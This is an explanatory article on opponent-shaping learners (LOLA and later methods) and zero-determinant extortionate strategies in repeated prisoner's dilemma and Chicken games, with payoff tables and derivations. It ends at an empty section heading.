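# Extortionate strategies learned by opponent-shaping agents in repeated games

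## What are naive learners and opponent-shaping learners?

Opponent shaping is an approach in multi-agent machine learning in which an agent chooses its behaviour partly to influence how another agent learns. Researchers study it mainly in repeated games, where two players face the same choice many times and each can respond to the other's earlier moves. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced the idea in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, with a method called LOLA, and most later work has used the same few games. Agents that learn to shape a co-player often push it into cooperating on terms that leave most of the benefit to themselves. Game theorists had already found fixed strategies with this property and called them extortionate.

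Researchers call the other agent an "opponent" by convention, but "co-player" is more accurate because the two agents' interests may conflict or partly match.

### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeatedly

The standard test case is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment, without communicating, whether to cooperate or to defect. Most of the work on opponent shaping uses the following payoffs, with the row player's payoff first:

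| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Player defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

A player gets one unit more by defecting, whatever the co-player does (0 instead of −1 against a cooperator, and −2 instead of −3 against a defector). If both players defect for this reason, each gets −2, although each would have got −1 if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone, and it is the only one in a single round. The order of the payoffs matters more than their exact values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) defines the game by T > R > P > S, where T is the payoff for a lone defector, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for a lone cooperator. P, here −2, is the baseline for measuring extortion.

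When a game is repeated, players can reward and punish each other for earlier moves, provided they do not know which round is the last. If they do know, defection is best in the last round, so cooperating in the round before earns nothing, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Researchers avoid this with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes a payoff t rounds in the future count γᵗ times as much as a payoff now. It makes little mathematical difference whether γ represents impatience or the probability that the game continues after each round. Foerster and colleagues set γ to 0.96, which means an average of 25 rounds if γ is the probability of continuing.

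The best-known strategy for the repeated game is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the co-player's last move. It won both of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. A single defection against it raises the defector's payoff from −1 to 0 in that round. To restore cooperation, the defector must then cooperate while tit-for-tat retaliates, which earns −3 instead of −1. The defector therefore gains 1 now and loses 2 a round later, which is worse than cooperating throughout unless a payoff next round counts for less than half as much as one now. Defecting forever is also worse than cooperating, since it earns 0 once and −2 from then on. Two tit-for-tat players are therefore in equilibrium at −1 each per round. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, at −2 each, and results known as folk theorems show that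 there are infinitely many other equilibria. Which one a pair of learners will reach depends on how they learn.

### Strategies, returns and small steps uphill

A memory-one strategy, such as tit-for-tat, needs to recall only the previous round. Five probabilities of cooperating describe it completely: one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* uses the same notation. In the table, C stands for cooperation and D for defection, and the player's own move comes first.

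| Strategy | First round | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In machine learning, a rule for choosing actions is called a policy, and the adjustable numbers that determine it are its parameters, usually written θ. For a memory-one policy, θ can be five real numbers, each of which a fixed S-shaped function converts into a probability. In more complex games, the policy is a neural network and θ is its weights.

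Two policies together determine how much each player can expect to earn. This quantity is the expected return, V₁(θ₁, θ₂) for player 1 and V₂(θ₁, θ₂) for player 2. It is the average over all the ways the game could go of the discounted sum of payoffs, and multiplying by 1 − γ puts it back on the scale of a single round. For memory-one policies no simulation is necessary. The two sets of probabilities give the chance of moving from each of the four outcomes to each of the others, which forms a 4 × 4 matrix M. If v is the list of chances of the four outcomes in the first round and r the list of player 1's payoffs (−1, −3, 0, −2), then

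V₁ = (1 − γ) · v · (I − γM)⁻¹ · r,

where I is the identity matrix. Much of the early work on opponent shaping relies on exact formulas of this kind, so its results in these small games are free of sampling noise.

Gradient ascent is the usual way to improve a policy. The gradient of V₁ with respect to θ₁ gives, for each of player 1's parameters, the rate at which the return changes as that parameter increases. The learner moves its parameters a short distance in the direction that increases the return fastest, recomputes the gradient, and repeats. Because each step uses only the gradient at the current point, the learner can settle on a policy that is better than those nearby but worse than one further away.

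### The naive learner

A naive learner applies gradient ascent to its own return and treats the co-player as part of the scenery. Its update is

new θ₁ = θ₁ + δ · ∇₁V₁(θ₁, θ₂),

where ∇₁ is the gradient with respect to the player's own parameters and δ is the step size. The co-player's θ₂ enters the formula as a constant, although the co-player is usually making an update of its own at the same moment. The newest work keeps this definition: Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, use a naive learner that takes one exact gradient step after each match. "Naive" refers only to the assumption about the co-player. A large neural network with a sophisticated training algorithm is still a naive learner if it makes that assumption, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes ordinary training in multi-agent settings as myopic in just this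 sense.

Two naive learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma usually end in mutual defection. In 50 training runs from random starting policies, Foerster and colleagues found that pairs with exact gradients learned to defect after every outcome and averaged −1.98 per round. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) reports the same figure. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) write in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* that cooperative equilibria exist but are notoriously hard to reach through self-interested reward maximisation.

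*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) analyses a simplified version of the game in which the reason is clear. Each player responds only to the co-player's last move, cooperating with probability p if that move was cooperation and q if it was defection. The difference r = p − q measures the player's reciprocity. Tit-for-tat has r = 1. Always defecting and always cooperating both have r = 0, because neither depends on what the co-player did. In this version, cooperating lowers the player's own payoff by c and raises the co-player's by b. The payoffs above are the case b = 2, c = 1, with 2 subtracted from every entry.

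Let x₁ and x₂ be the long-run shares of rounds in which players 1 and 2 cooperate. Player 2 cooperates at a base rate q₂, and more often by r₂ for every unit of cooperation it receives:

x₂ = q₂ + r₂x₁.

Player 1's average payoff is then

bx₂ − cx₁ = bq₂ + (br₂ − c)x₁.

Each extra unit of cooperation costs player 1 the amount c and brings back br₂. Cooperating more pays only if the co-player's reciprocity exceeds c/b, which is one half for the standard payoffs. (Wolfe and Plotkin leave out discounting; with γ at 0.96 the threshold rises to about 0.52.)

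Random starting policies seldom meet that condition. If p and q are equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, r exceeds one half only one time in eight. Most learners therefore start against a co-player with whom cooperating lowers their own payoff, and their first steps lead towards defection. Once both defect unconditionally, r is 0 on each side, and any small move back towards cooperation lowers a learner's payoff without making the co-player cooperate more. If both started near tit-for-tat, the gradient would favour cooperation instead, but a learner that follows only its local gradient cannot get there from defection.

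Isolated pairs strongly tend to drift this way, but larger groups can escape it. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 naive learners, each playing all the others. When all had the same step size, the population ended in unconditional defection. When step sizes varied widely, it settled on generous tit-for-tat, which always returns cooperation and, at these payoffs, forgives a defection half the time. The slow learners had stayed highly reciprocal while the fast ones moved toward defection, and this later made cooperation profitable for everyone. Small random disturbances in the updates also allowed a population with uniform step sizes to escape defection, but not an isolated pair.

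### Shaping the co-player's learning

In the formula for player 1's payoff, the slope br₂ − c depends only on player 2. By symmetry, player 1's reciprocity determines whether player 2's next step is towards cooperation or away from it. Player 1 gains b from every unit of player 2's cooperation, but the naive update has no term for player 1's influence on that step.

An opponent-shaping agent takes into account how its behaviour changes what its co-player learns. Because that learning affects the agent's later payoffs, the agent can choose its behaviour for this effect as well as for its immediate payoff. A LOLA agent predicts the co-player's next gradient step and calculates how its own parameters alter that step. Later methods treat each episode as one move in a larger "meta-game" and learn by trial and error which moves lead to higher payoffs.

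An episode is one complete run of the repeated game. Within an episode, the players act round by round while their policies stay fixed. When tit-for-tat retaliates, for example, its moves change but its five probabilities do not. Between episodes, the players learn by adjusting θ based on how the last episode went. Foerster and colleagues compare this to a fleet of self-driving cars whose operator periodically collects the driving data, trains a new policy and sends it out. A naive learner considers only the current episode when it makes decisions. A shaper optimises over many episodes, so it may accept a poor result in one to influence the policy its co-player uses in the next.

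An experiment by Lee and colleagues shows the effect of the slow timescale. Their shaper, DUOS, played a naive learner for 50 matches of 20 rounds each, with somewhat different payoffs. At first, each cooperated in about half of the rounds. By the end, the naive learner was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. When the researchers reran the matches with DUOS's final policy fixed from the first match, the naive learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. The earlier cooperation had come from how DUOS's policy changed between matches, since a policy that mostly defects from the start gives a learner little reason to cooperate.

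A fixed policy can also shape a learner if its reciprocity is high enough. Against tit-for-tat the slope is 2 × 1 − 1 = 1, and a naive learner moves towards full cooperation, where both players earn −1. Any positive slope is enough for this. If a player returns cooperation 60% of the time and never cooperates after a defection, its reciprocity is 0.6 and the slope is 0.2, so the naive learner still does best to cooperate in every round. In the long run the learner averages −1.8, barely above the −2 of mutual defection, while the other player averages −0.6.

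The term "extortionate" for such lopsided bargains comes from Press and Dyson (2012). Their paper, *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that one player can use strategies they called zero-determinant to enforce an "extortionate linear relation" between the two scores. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* defines extortion as an algebraic condition on a strategy's probabilities of cooperating, so the word doesn't imply a spoken threat or any intent.

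### Chicken

In the prisoner's dilemma an extortioner has to cooperate some of the time, because a co-player who meets nothing but defection does best to defect as well. The game of Chicken works differently. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Lu and colleagues use these payoffs:

| | Co-player swerves | Co-player goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Player swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
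| **Player goes straight** | +1, −1 | −100, −100 |

Swerving counts as cooperation and going straight as defection. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is worse than cooperating alone: a player who swerves alone gets −1, while a crash gives each player −100. The best reply is the opposite of the co-player's move, so neither move is always best. If the co-player goes straight with probability x, swerving earns −x on average and going straight earns 1 − 101x, so going straight is better only when x is below 1%.

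Two naive learners do well in Chicken because the penalty for a crash is so large. Lu and colleagues found that they average about 0 per round, the payoff when both swerve, so selfish gradient steps do not lead to the worst outcome in every game. The large penalty also makes a naive learner easy to exploit. A player who always goes straight, and so never rewards the co-player, gets +1 per round once the co-player has learned to swerve. Political scientists and economists use Chicken to describe brinkmanship for this reason. The tactic works only if the other side gives way, since two players who both go straight lose 100 each per round.

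## How can a fixed strategy extort a player who adapts to it?

An extortioner in the prisoner's dilemma must cooperate just often enough that its co-player scores higher by cooperating, while keeping most of the benefit for itself. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* shows exactly how to construct such strategies. They are memory-one strategies, in which each move depends only on the outcome of the previous round. Against a co-player that only adjusts its play to increase its own payoff, the extortioner can leave its strategy unchanged.

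Press and Dyson (2012), in *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"*, trace the discovery to a program that kept crashing. Press was using it to search for stable pairs of memory-one strategies, and the crashes all occurred at points on one plane. The program relied on each player's strategy affecting that player's own score, which was not the case at those points. Press showed the finding to the physicist Freeman Dyson, who sent back the general result a day later.

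### From two strategies to a linear relation

The extortioner is player 1 and the target is player 2. Player 1 cooperates with probability p₁, p₂, p₃ or p₄ after the outcomes CC, CD, DC and DD, where the first letter is player 1's move. Player 2's probabilities after the same outcomes are q₁ to q₄. The probabilities of the next outcome depend only on the last one, so the game is a Markov chain. After CC, for example, the probability of another CC is p₁q₁ and the probability of CD is p₁(1 − q₁). These probabilities are the entries of the matrix M in the earlier formula for expected returns.

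Suppose for now that there is no discounting. Over a long game, the shares of rounds spent in the four outcomes settle at a list w that one more round leaves unchanged, so w(M − I) = 0. (A few extreme strategies, such as always repeating one's own last move, need not lead to a unique w.)

Press and Dyson turn long-run averages into determinants. A determinant is a single number computed from a square array. Adding one column to another leaves it unchanged, and it is zero if two columns are identical. By Cramer's rule, w(M − I) = 0 makes the entries of w proportional, up to sign, to 3 × 3 determinants taken from the first three columns of M − I. For any list a of four numbers, the average of a over the long run is therefore proportional to a 4 × 4 determinant, D(a), with a as its last column. Adding the first column to the second and to the third gives this array:

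| Last outcome | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | p₁q₁ − 1 | p₁ − 1 | q₁ − 1 | a₁ |
| CD | p₂q₂ | p₂ − 1 | q₂ | a₂ |
| DC | p₃q₃ | p₃ | q₃ − 1 | a₃ |
| DD | p₄q₄ | p₄ | q₄ | a₄ |

Column 2 contains only player 1's probabilities because the chance of moving to CC plus the chance of moving to CD is the chance that player 1 cooperates.

Let u₁ = (−1, −3, 0, −2) and u₂ = (−1, 0, −3, −2) be the two players' payoffs in the four outcomes. Their average payoffs are s₁ = D(u₁)/D(1) and s₂ = D(u₂)/D(1), where D(1) has ones in its last column and makes the shares add up to 1. A determinant is linear in each column, so any weighted sum of the two scores has the same form:

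αs₁ + βs₂ + k = D(αu₁ + βu₂ + k) / D(1).

Player 1 can now choose its four probabilities so that column 2 equals αu₁ + βu₂ + k, entry by entry. Columns 2 and 4 are then identical, the determinant is zero, and

αs₁ + βs₂ + k = 0

whatever player 2 does. Hence the name "zero-determinant". Player 1 cannot enforce every such relation, because the probabilities it requires must lie between 0 and 1.

The result can also be derived without determinants. Ueda and Fujita (2025), in *Zero-determinant strategies in repeated continuously-relaxed games*, describe functions like column 2 as the difference between a strategy and one that repeats its own last move. So column 2 gives the expected change in player 1's cooperation from one round to the next. That change must average zero in the long run, since a rate of cooperation cannot rise or fall forever. If column 2 equals αu₁ + βu₂ + k, then this combination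 of payoffs must also average zero. The argument does not depend on how player 2 chooses its moves, and Press and Dyson prove that player 2 cannot avoid the relation by using a longer memory or rapidly changing its strategy.

### An extortioner with χ = 3

An extortioner enforces

s₁ − P = χ(s₂ − P), with χ greater than 1.

To do this it sets column 2 equal to φ[(u₁ − P) − χ(u₂ − P)], where φ is a positive scale factor. The four probabilities follow:

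- p₁ = 1 − φ(χ − 1)(R − P)
- p₂ = 1 − φ[(P − S) + χ(T − P)]
- p₃ = φ[(T − P) + χ(P − S)]
- p₄ = 0

With the payoffs 0, −1, −2 and −3, and with χ = 3 and φ = 0.1, the calculation runs as follows.

| Last outcome | Extortioner's gain over P | Target's gain over P | First gain minus 3 × second | Times 0.1 | Probability of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 1 | 1 | −2 | −0.2 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
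| CD | −1 | 2 | −7 | −0.7 | 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 |
| DC | 2 | −1 | 5 | 0.5 | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fourth column shows how far each outcome departs from the three-to-one terms. After CC the two players have gained equally, which is less than the extortioner's terms require, so it defects 20% of the time. After CD it is much further behind and usually defects. After DC it is ahead of its terms and cooperates half the time, which gives the target some reason to keep cooperating. The parameter φ determines how strongly the extortioner corrects each departure but does not change the terms. Here φ can be at most 1/7, because a larger value would make p₂ negative.

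Against a target that always cooperates, only CC and DC occur. Play moves from CC to DC with probability 0.2 and back with probability 0.5, so 5/7 of rounds are CC and 2/7 are DC. The extortioner averages −5/7 (about −0.71) and the target −11/7 (about −1.57), so their gains over −2 are 9/7 and 3/7, a ratio of three to one. If the target cooperates at random half the time, the extortioner averages −1.36 and the target −1.79, and the ratio of gains is again three to one. If the target always defects, both average −2.

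There is a simpler description of the bargain in this particular game. A player's average payoff is −2, plus 2 for each unit of the co-player's cooperation, minus 1 for each unit of its own. If x₁ and x₂ are the shares of rounds in which the two players cooperate, the extortion condition becomes

2x₂ − x₁ = χ(2x₁ − x₂), so x₁ = x₂ · (χ + 2)/(2χ + 1).

With χ = 3, the extortioner returns five units of cooperation for every seven it receives. At the largest possible φ, 1/7, it cooperates with probability 5/7 whenever the target has just cooperated, and never otherwise. This is tit-for-tat, except that it sometimes defects after the target cooperates. The player in the previous section who returned cooperation 60% of the time was also a zero-determinant extortioner, with χ = 7.

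### Why the target goes along

The target's gain over mutual defection is 2x₁ − x₂, which becomes 3x₂/7 when x₁ = 5x₂/7. Each additional unit of cooperation by the target directly lowers its payoff by 1 but raises it by 10/7 through the extortioner's response, so its best reply is to cooperate in every round. Defecting would reduce both players' payoffs.

Press and Dyson call a naive learner an "evolutionary player". (Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak, two founders of evolutionary game theory, objected to the label in Press and Dyson's exchange with commentators, because such a player adapts, whereas evolution needs a population.)

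In this game, the target's payoff rises exactly in step with its overall rate of cooperation, so every change that raises its payoff also makes it cooperate more. This helps a target that learns by small steps, since such a learner can't always find a best reply. Two naive learners get stuck at unconditional defection, but a target facing the extortionate strategy can leave it, because a small increase in its probability of cooperating after DD raises its payoff by 3/7 of that increase.

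Press and Dyson tested the point numerically with the more common payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. An extortioner with χ = 5 faced a learner that changed its strategy in small steps, each raising its own payoff, under ten different assumptions about how easily each of its probabilities could change. In all ten runs, the learner ended at its highest attainable score of 1.59 and the extortioner at 3.94. Press and Dyson had no general proof that a path upwards always exists. Chen and Zinger later proved a stronger result. As *Payoff landscapes and the robustness of selfish optimization in iterated games* (2021) summarises it, every path along which the learner's payoff keeps rising to at least a local optimum leads to the maximum payoff attainable against the extortioner. The proof requires 2P < S + T < 2R, which means that taking turns to exploit each other is better than mutual defection and worse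 than mutual cooperation. The payoffs used here satisfy this condition (−4 < −3 < −2). According to *Adapting paths against zero-determinant strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemma games* (2021), a learner that takes large steps also reaches that maximum.

The condition on the payoffs matters because extortion works on a naive learner only when small changes toward cooperation from its current strategy raise its payoff. If mutual defection paid −1.2 instead of −2, with everything else unchanged, S + T would fall below 2P. Press and Dyson's formula would then give a negative slope at unconditional defection. A learner starting there would stay, although full cooperation would still earn it more.

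### The ceiling on extortion

A greedier extortioner cooperates less in return, so the target has less reason to cooperate. The table gives the average payoffs when the target always cooperates.

| χ | Cooperation returned per unit received | Extortioner | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 2 | 0.80 | −0.80 | −1.40 |
| 3 | 0.71 | −0.71 | −1.57 |
| 7 | 0.60 | −0.60 | −1.80 |
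| 20 | 0.54 | −0.54 | −1.93 |
| No limit | 0.50 | −0.50 | −2.00 |

The extortioner's payoff in the third column is −(χ + 2)/(2χ + 1), which approaches −0.5 as χ grows. The target's gain over −2 is 3/(2χ + 1), which approaches zero. In the limit, the target gets the same payoff from cooperating as from defecting, so a learner has no incentive to cooperate. Close to the limit, its payoff rises very little as it cooperates more. The extortioner also gets most of its possible gain from modest values of χ. Moving from fair terms (χ = 1) to χ = 3 raises its payoff by 0.29, and increasing χ further can add only another 0.21.

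The ceiling of −0.5 also applies to strategies that are not zero-determinant. A player can always secure at least −2 by defecting in every round. If the target gets at least −2, it can cooperate at most twice as often as the other player. The other player therefore does best when it cooperates half the time and the target always cooperates, which gives it −0.5.

A target that averages less than −2 is therefore not under zero-determinant extortion, where its gain over −2 is 3x₂/(2χ + 1), which cannot be negative however badly it plays. One example is the naive learner that faced DUOS, the shaper of Lee and colleagues. At the payoffs used here, the two agents' final rates of cooperation would give DUOS about −0.31 and the learner about −2.60, outside both limits. No fixed policy could keep a learner there, because the learner would improve its payoff by defecting.

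### Fair and generous strategies

Extortionate strategies are a subset of zero-determinant strategies. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* (Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen, 2013) describes each zero-determinant strategy by two numbers: a baseline, which is the payoff it would get against itself, and a slope, which is 1/χ. The strategy confines the two players' payoffs, plotted against each other, to a line that crosses the diagonal of equal payoffs at the baseline.

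An extortioner's baseline is P. It never scores less than its co-player, but it earns only P against a copy of itself. Tit-for-tat is the fair case, χ = 1, in which the line is the diagonal. With the payoffs here, the formulas give tit-for-tat when χ = 1 and φ = 1/3.

A generous strategy has its baseline at R, the payoff for mutual cooperation, and enforces R − s₁ = χ(R − s₂). *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* (2013) defines it so that any departure from mutual cooperation lowers the generous player's payoff by more than the co-player's. Keeping the baseline at P and lowering χ below 1 would not achieve this, because the formula for p₁ would then give a probability greater than 1.

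| Strategy | After CC, CD, DC, DD | Payoffs against a full cooperator (own, co-player's) | Payoffs against a constant defector (own, co-player's) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortionate, χ = 3 | 0.8, 0.3, 0.5, 0 | −0.71, −1.57 | −2, −2 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1, 0, 1, 0 | −1, −1 | −2, −2 |
| Generous, χ = 3 | 1, 0.5, 0.7, 0.2 | −1, −1 | −2.29, −1.43 |

All three strategies reward cooperation, so a learner that adjusts its play to increase its own payoff ends up cooperating fully with any of them. They differ in which player gives up payoff while the learner is adapting and in how the two players split the gains from cooperation.

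As χ grows without limit, a generous strategy becomes an equalizer, which fixes the co-player's score regardless of what the co-player does. The generous tit-for-tat on which Wolfe and Plotkin's population settled is an equalizer at these payoffs, so its co-player averages −1 in every case. Press and Dyson show that a player can fix the other's score anywhere between P and R, but cannot fix its own. They add that a player could switch slowly between equalizers to reward its co-player for any pattern of behaviour it chose, such as some property of the last 1,000 moves. The co-player would then be adapting to rewards that the first player had designed. This comes close to full opponent shaping, because the first player changes its policy while the other player learns.

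### Recognising extortion in observed play

A strategy no longer meets the definition if any of its four probabilities changes slightly, so trained agents seldom meet it exactly. For example, M-FOS, the model-free shaper of Lu and colleagues, only approximates zero-determinant extortion. Researchers therefore need a way to measure how close a strategy comes.

*Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, by Vincent Knight and colleagues, derives three conditions for checking whether a strategy with known probabilities is extortionate. For the payoffs here, they reduce to p₁ = p₂ + p₃, p₄ = 0 and p₂ + p₃ < 1. The example meets all three, since 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. Tit-for-tat fails only the last, because its p₂ and p₃ add up to 1.

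When a strategy is known only from its play, Knight and colleagues estimate its four cooperation probabilities by counting moves, then choose α and β to bring α(u₁ − P) + β(u₂ − P) as close as possible to the observed column 2. The error is the sum of the remaining squared differences, and the estimate of χ is −β/α. Suppose an agent cooperates with probabilities 0.9, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.05. The best fit is α = 0.133 and β = −0.267, which gives χ = 2 and an error of 0.006. This agent is close to extortionate, but changing one probability by 0.1 and another by 0.05 was enough to move the estimate of χ from 3 to 2. Extortion factors reported for trained agents therefore deserve some caution.

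The error and the estimate of χ are informative only when read together. Always defecting fits the zero-determinant form perfectly at these payoffs, but with χ = −2, so it is not extortion. In Knight and colleagues' results, win-stay, lose-shift has an estimated χ of 16, but with an error of 1.24, so that estimate means little. The method worked well on truly extortionate strategies. From matches of 2,000 turns, each repeated 60 times, it estimated χ as 3.002 when the true value was 3.

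Short records of play are unreliable. In one illustration by Knight and colleagues, 20 turns of a known extortioner gave estimates that did not fit the definition at all. Some outcomes may also never occur. For example, a target that has fully given in never defects, so the record doesn't show how the extortioner responds to defection. They fill such gaps with the strategy's overall rate of cooperation, or suggest adding noise to the game. Pairing the suspected extortioner with other co-players would also show the missing responses, though a strategy with a longer memory may treat different co-players differently. In a tournament of 204 strategies, the top scorers extorted many of the weaker entrants but not one another.

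Another check is to run the strategy against many co-players and plot the pairs of payoffs. Hilbe and colleagues show that the points generally fill a polygon, but fall on a line if the strategy is zero-determinant. For extortion, the line must pass through the point where both players get P, and the strategy's own payoff must rise faster than the co-player's. With the payoffs used here, a line alone is weak evidence of extortion, because any strategy that responds only to the co-player's last move produces one. Dimou and McAvoy (2025), in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, illustrate this with mixtures of tit-for-tat and constant defection. Every mixture produces a line when payoffs have this additive form, but with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 the mixtures generally produce a two-dimensional region.

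The last check is to freeze the strategy and work out the target's best reply, which against an extortioner is full cooperation. A mixture that returns cooperation less than half the time still yields a straight line through the right point, but the target does best to defect. DUOS fails this check as well, because its final policy drew little cooperation from the naive learner when it was fixed from the start. Its lopsided scores at the end of training, viewed alone, could easily have been mistaken for extortion.

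### Discounting and games that end

Press and Dyson assumed a game that never ends, whereas most experiments with learning agents discount later rounds. Extortion still works with small changes. *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games* (2017) shows that the extortioner can defect in the first round and divide its four cooperation probabilities by the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.96, the probabilities in the example become 0.83, 0.31, 0.52 and 0. The increase compensates for delay, because the target loses by cooperating now and the extortioner reciprocates a round later, when payoffs count for less. The extortioner must open with defection because an opponent who always defects would otherwise gain in the first round, and a finite future could not cancel that gain.

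Because of this correction, extortion also requires a minimum discount factor. To return 5/7 of the value it receives, the extortioner must cooperate with probability 5/7 divided by the discount factor, which exceeds 1 if the discount factor is below 5/7. Dimou and McAvoy prove that the minimum holds for strategies of any complexity. For the payoffs here, their formula for it is (χ + 2)/(2χ + 1). With χ = 3, the minimum is 5/7, so the game must last at least 3.5 rounds on average. A larger χ lowers the minimum because the extortioner returns less. At a discount factor of 0.96, an extortioner can enforce any χ above about 1.13.

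Dimou and McAvoy show, however, that no strategy can enforce exactly equal payoffs in any discounted prisoner's dilemma. Against tit-for-tat, for example, a constant defector gains a lead on its first move and keeps it, and at a discount factor of 0.96 that lead is worth 0.12 per round. They also show that a strategy with unlimited memory can enforce nothing more than one that considers only the co-player's last move and the probabilities it used to choose its own last move.

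If both players know which round is the last, a target facing a fixed extortioner has reason to defect in that round, because the extortioner cannot respond afterwards. This does not make earlier cooperation unravel the way it would if both players reasoned backwards, because the extortioner's strategy stays the same.

Other recent work changes the game itself. Ueda and Fujita let players observe each other's move probabilities in each round as well as the resulting moves, and prove that this widens the range of relations a player can enforce in some games. Liu, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Positive and Negative Determinant Strategies in Repeated Games with Behavior-Value Inconsistency*, give each player a private inclination to cooperate or defect and a penalty for acting against it. A player then cannot enforce an exact relation between the two payoffs, because its co-player's payoff depends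 on something it cannot observe and so cannot match through its own choice of probabilities. Under certain conditions it can still enforce an inequality, for instance that it always earns more than its co-player.

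## How does LOLA shape its co-player, and does it extort?

The designer of a zero-determinant extortioner chooses a relation between the players' payoffs in advance and solves for the cooperation probabilities that enforce it. LOLA is a rule for updating a policy and has no such relation built in, so any reciprocity or extortion has to emerge from its gradient steps. Foerster and colleagues derived LOLA by changing the objective of a naive learner.

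### Looking one step ahead

Where a naive learner improves V₁(θ₁, θ₂), a LOLA agent improves V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its return after the co-player has taken one more learning step. It assumes that the co-player is a naive learner, so the predicted step is

Δθ₂ = η · ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂).

*COLA* (2022) defines the look-ahead rate η as the learning rate that the agent assumes for its co-player, which may differ from the real one. The predicted step depends on θ₁ because what the co-player learns depends on how player 1 plays.

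If the step is small, a first-order expansion gives

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ · ∇₂V₁(θ₁, θ₂).

The added product is the co-player's predicted movement times player 1's gain per unit of that movement. Player 1 now differentiates the whole expression with respect to its own parameters. V₁(θ₁, θ₂) yields the ordinary gradient. Both factors of the product depend on θ₁, so the product rule yields two more terms. Foerster and colleagues kept only the one that captures how θ₁ changes the co-player's step. The update is then

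new θ₁ = θ₁ + δ · ∇₁V₁ + δη · (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂.

The original LOLA update omits the term for how θ₁ changes the value of player 2's learning step to player 1. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) restores this term to make learning more stable.

The last part of the update, the shaping term, is the product of two factors. The first, ∇₂V₁, measures how V₁ changes with each of the co-player's parameters. The second, ∇₁∇₂V₂, is a matrix of mixed second derivatives, whose entries measure how changing one of player 1's parameters changes one component of the co-player's gradient. Their product gives the direction in which player 1 should change its parameters to benefit most from the co-player's next step. If V₁ does not depend on the co-player's parameters, or player 1 cannot affect the co-player's gradient, the term is zero and LOLA reduces to naive learning.

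### Why shaping needs conditional policies

The shaping term vanishes in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma at the standard payoffs. Let player 1 cooperate with probability x and player 2 with probability y. Player 2's expected payoff is

V₂ = xyR + x(1 − y)T + (1 − x)yS + (1 − x)(1 − y)P.

The co-player's expected payoff has slope x(R − T) + (1 − x)(S − P) in y, which changes with x at the rate R − S − T + P. With R = −1, S = −3, T = 0 and P = −2, this rate is −1 + 3 − 0 − 2 = 0. The co-player loses 1 by cooperating whatever player 1 does, so player 1 cannot influence what the co-player learns. With R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1, the rate is −1. The co-player then gains more by defecting when player 1 cooperates, so the shaping term pushes player 1 further towards defection.

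Repetition changes this because player 1 can make its moves depend on the co-player's. Suppose that the co-player cooperates with probability y in every round, while player 1 cooperates with probability p after cooperation and q after defection. For simplicity, let these probabilities be the parameters themselves and leave out discounting. Player 1 then cooperates in a share py + q(1 − y) of rounds, and the co-player's payoff changes with y at the rate 2(p − q) − 1, which rises with player 1's reciprocity, p − q. The two components of player 1's LOLA gradient are

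- for p: −y + 2η(2 − p + q)
- for q: −(1 − y) − 2η(2 − p + q)

If all three probabilities are one half, a naive learner's gradient is −0.5 for both p and q, so it cooperates less after either move. With η = 0.25, the LOLA gradient is +0.5 for p and −1.5 for q. The LOLA agent cooperates more after cooperation and much less after defection, which moves it towards tit-for-tat.

The same formulas also show why a LOLA agent might not stop at fair terms. Returning cooperation always directly lowers the agent's own payoff (the −y in the first line), and the loss is largest when the co-player cooperates in every round. In the experiments, an S-shaped function turns parameters into probabilities, so a co-player close to full cooperation barely changes its policy in response to its gradient. The shaping term then fades, and the ordinary gradient pushes the agent to return less cooperation. The update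 doesn't fix the point where these two terms balance, so LOLA has no built-in extortion factor.

Conditional policies can make shaping possible even without repetition. In *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020), players in a prisoner's dilemma can simulate each other before they move and base their choice on the result. Pairs of LOLA learners that started close to a policy of simulating and then reciprocating continued to simulate with probability near one. They sometimes cooperated after a simulated defection, but rarely enough that the other player still had an incentive to cooperate.

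### What LOLA agents learn against each other

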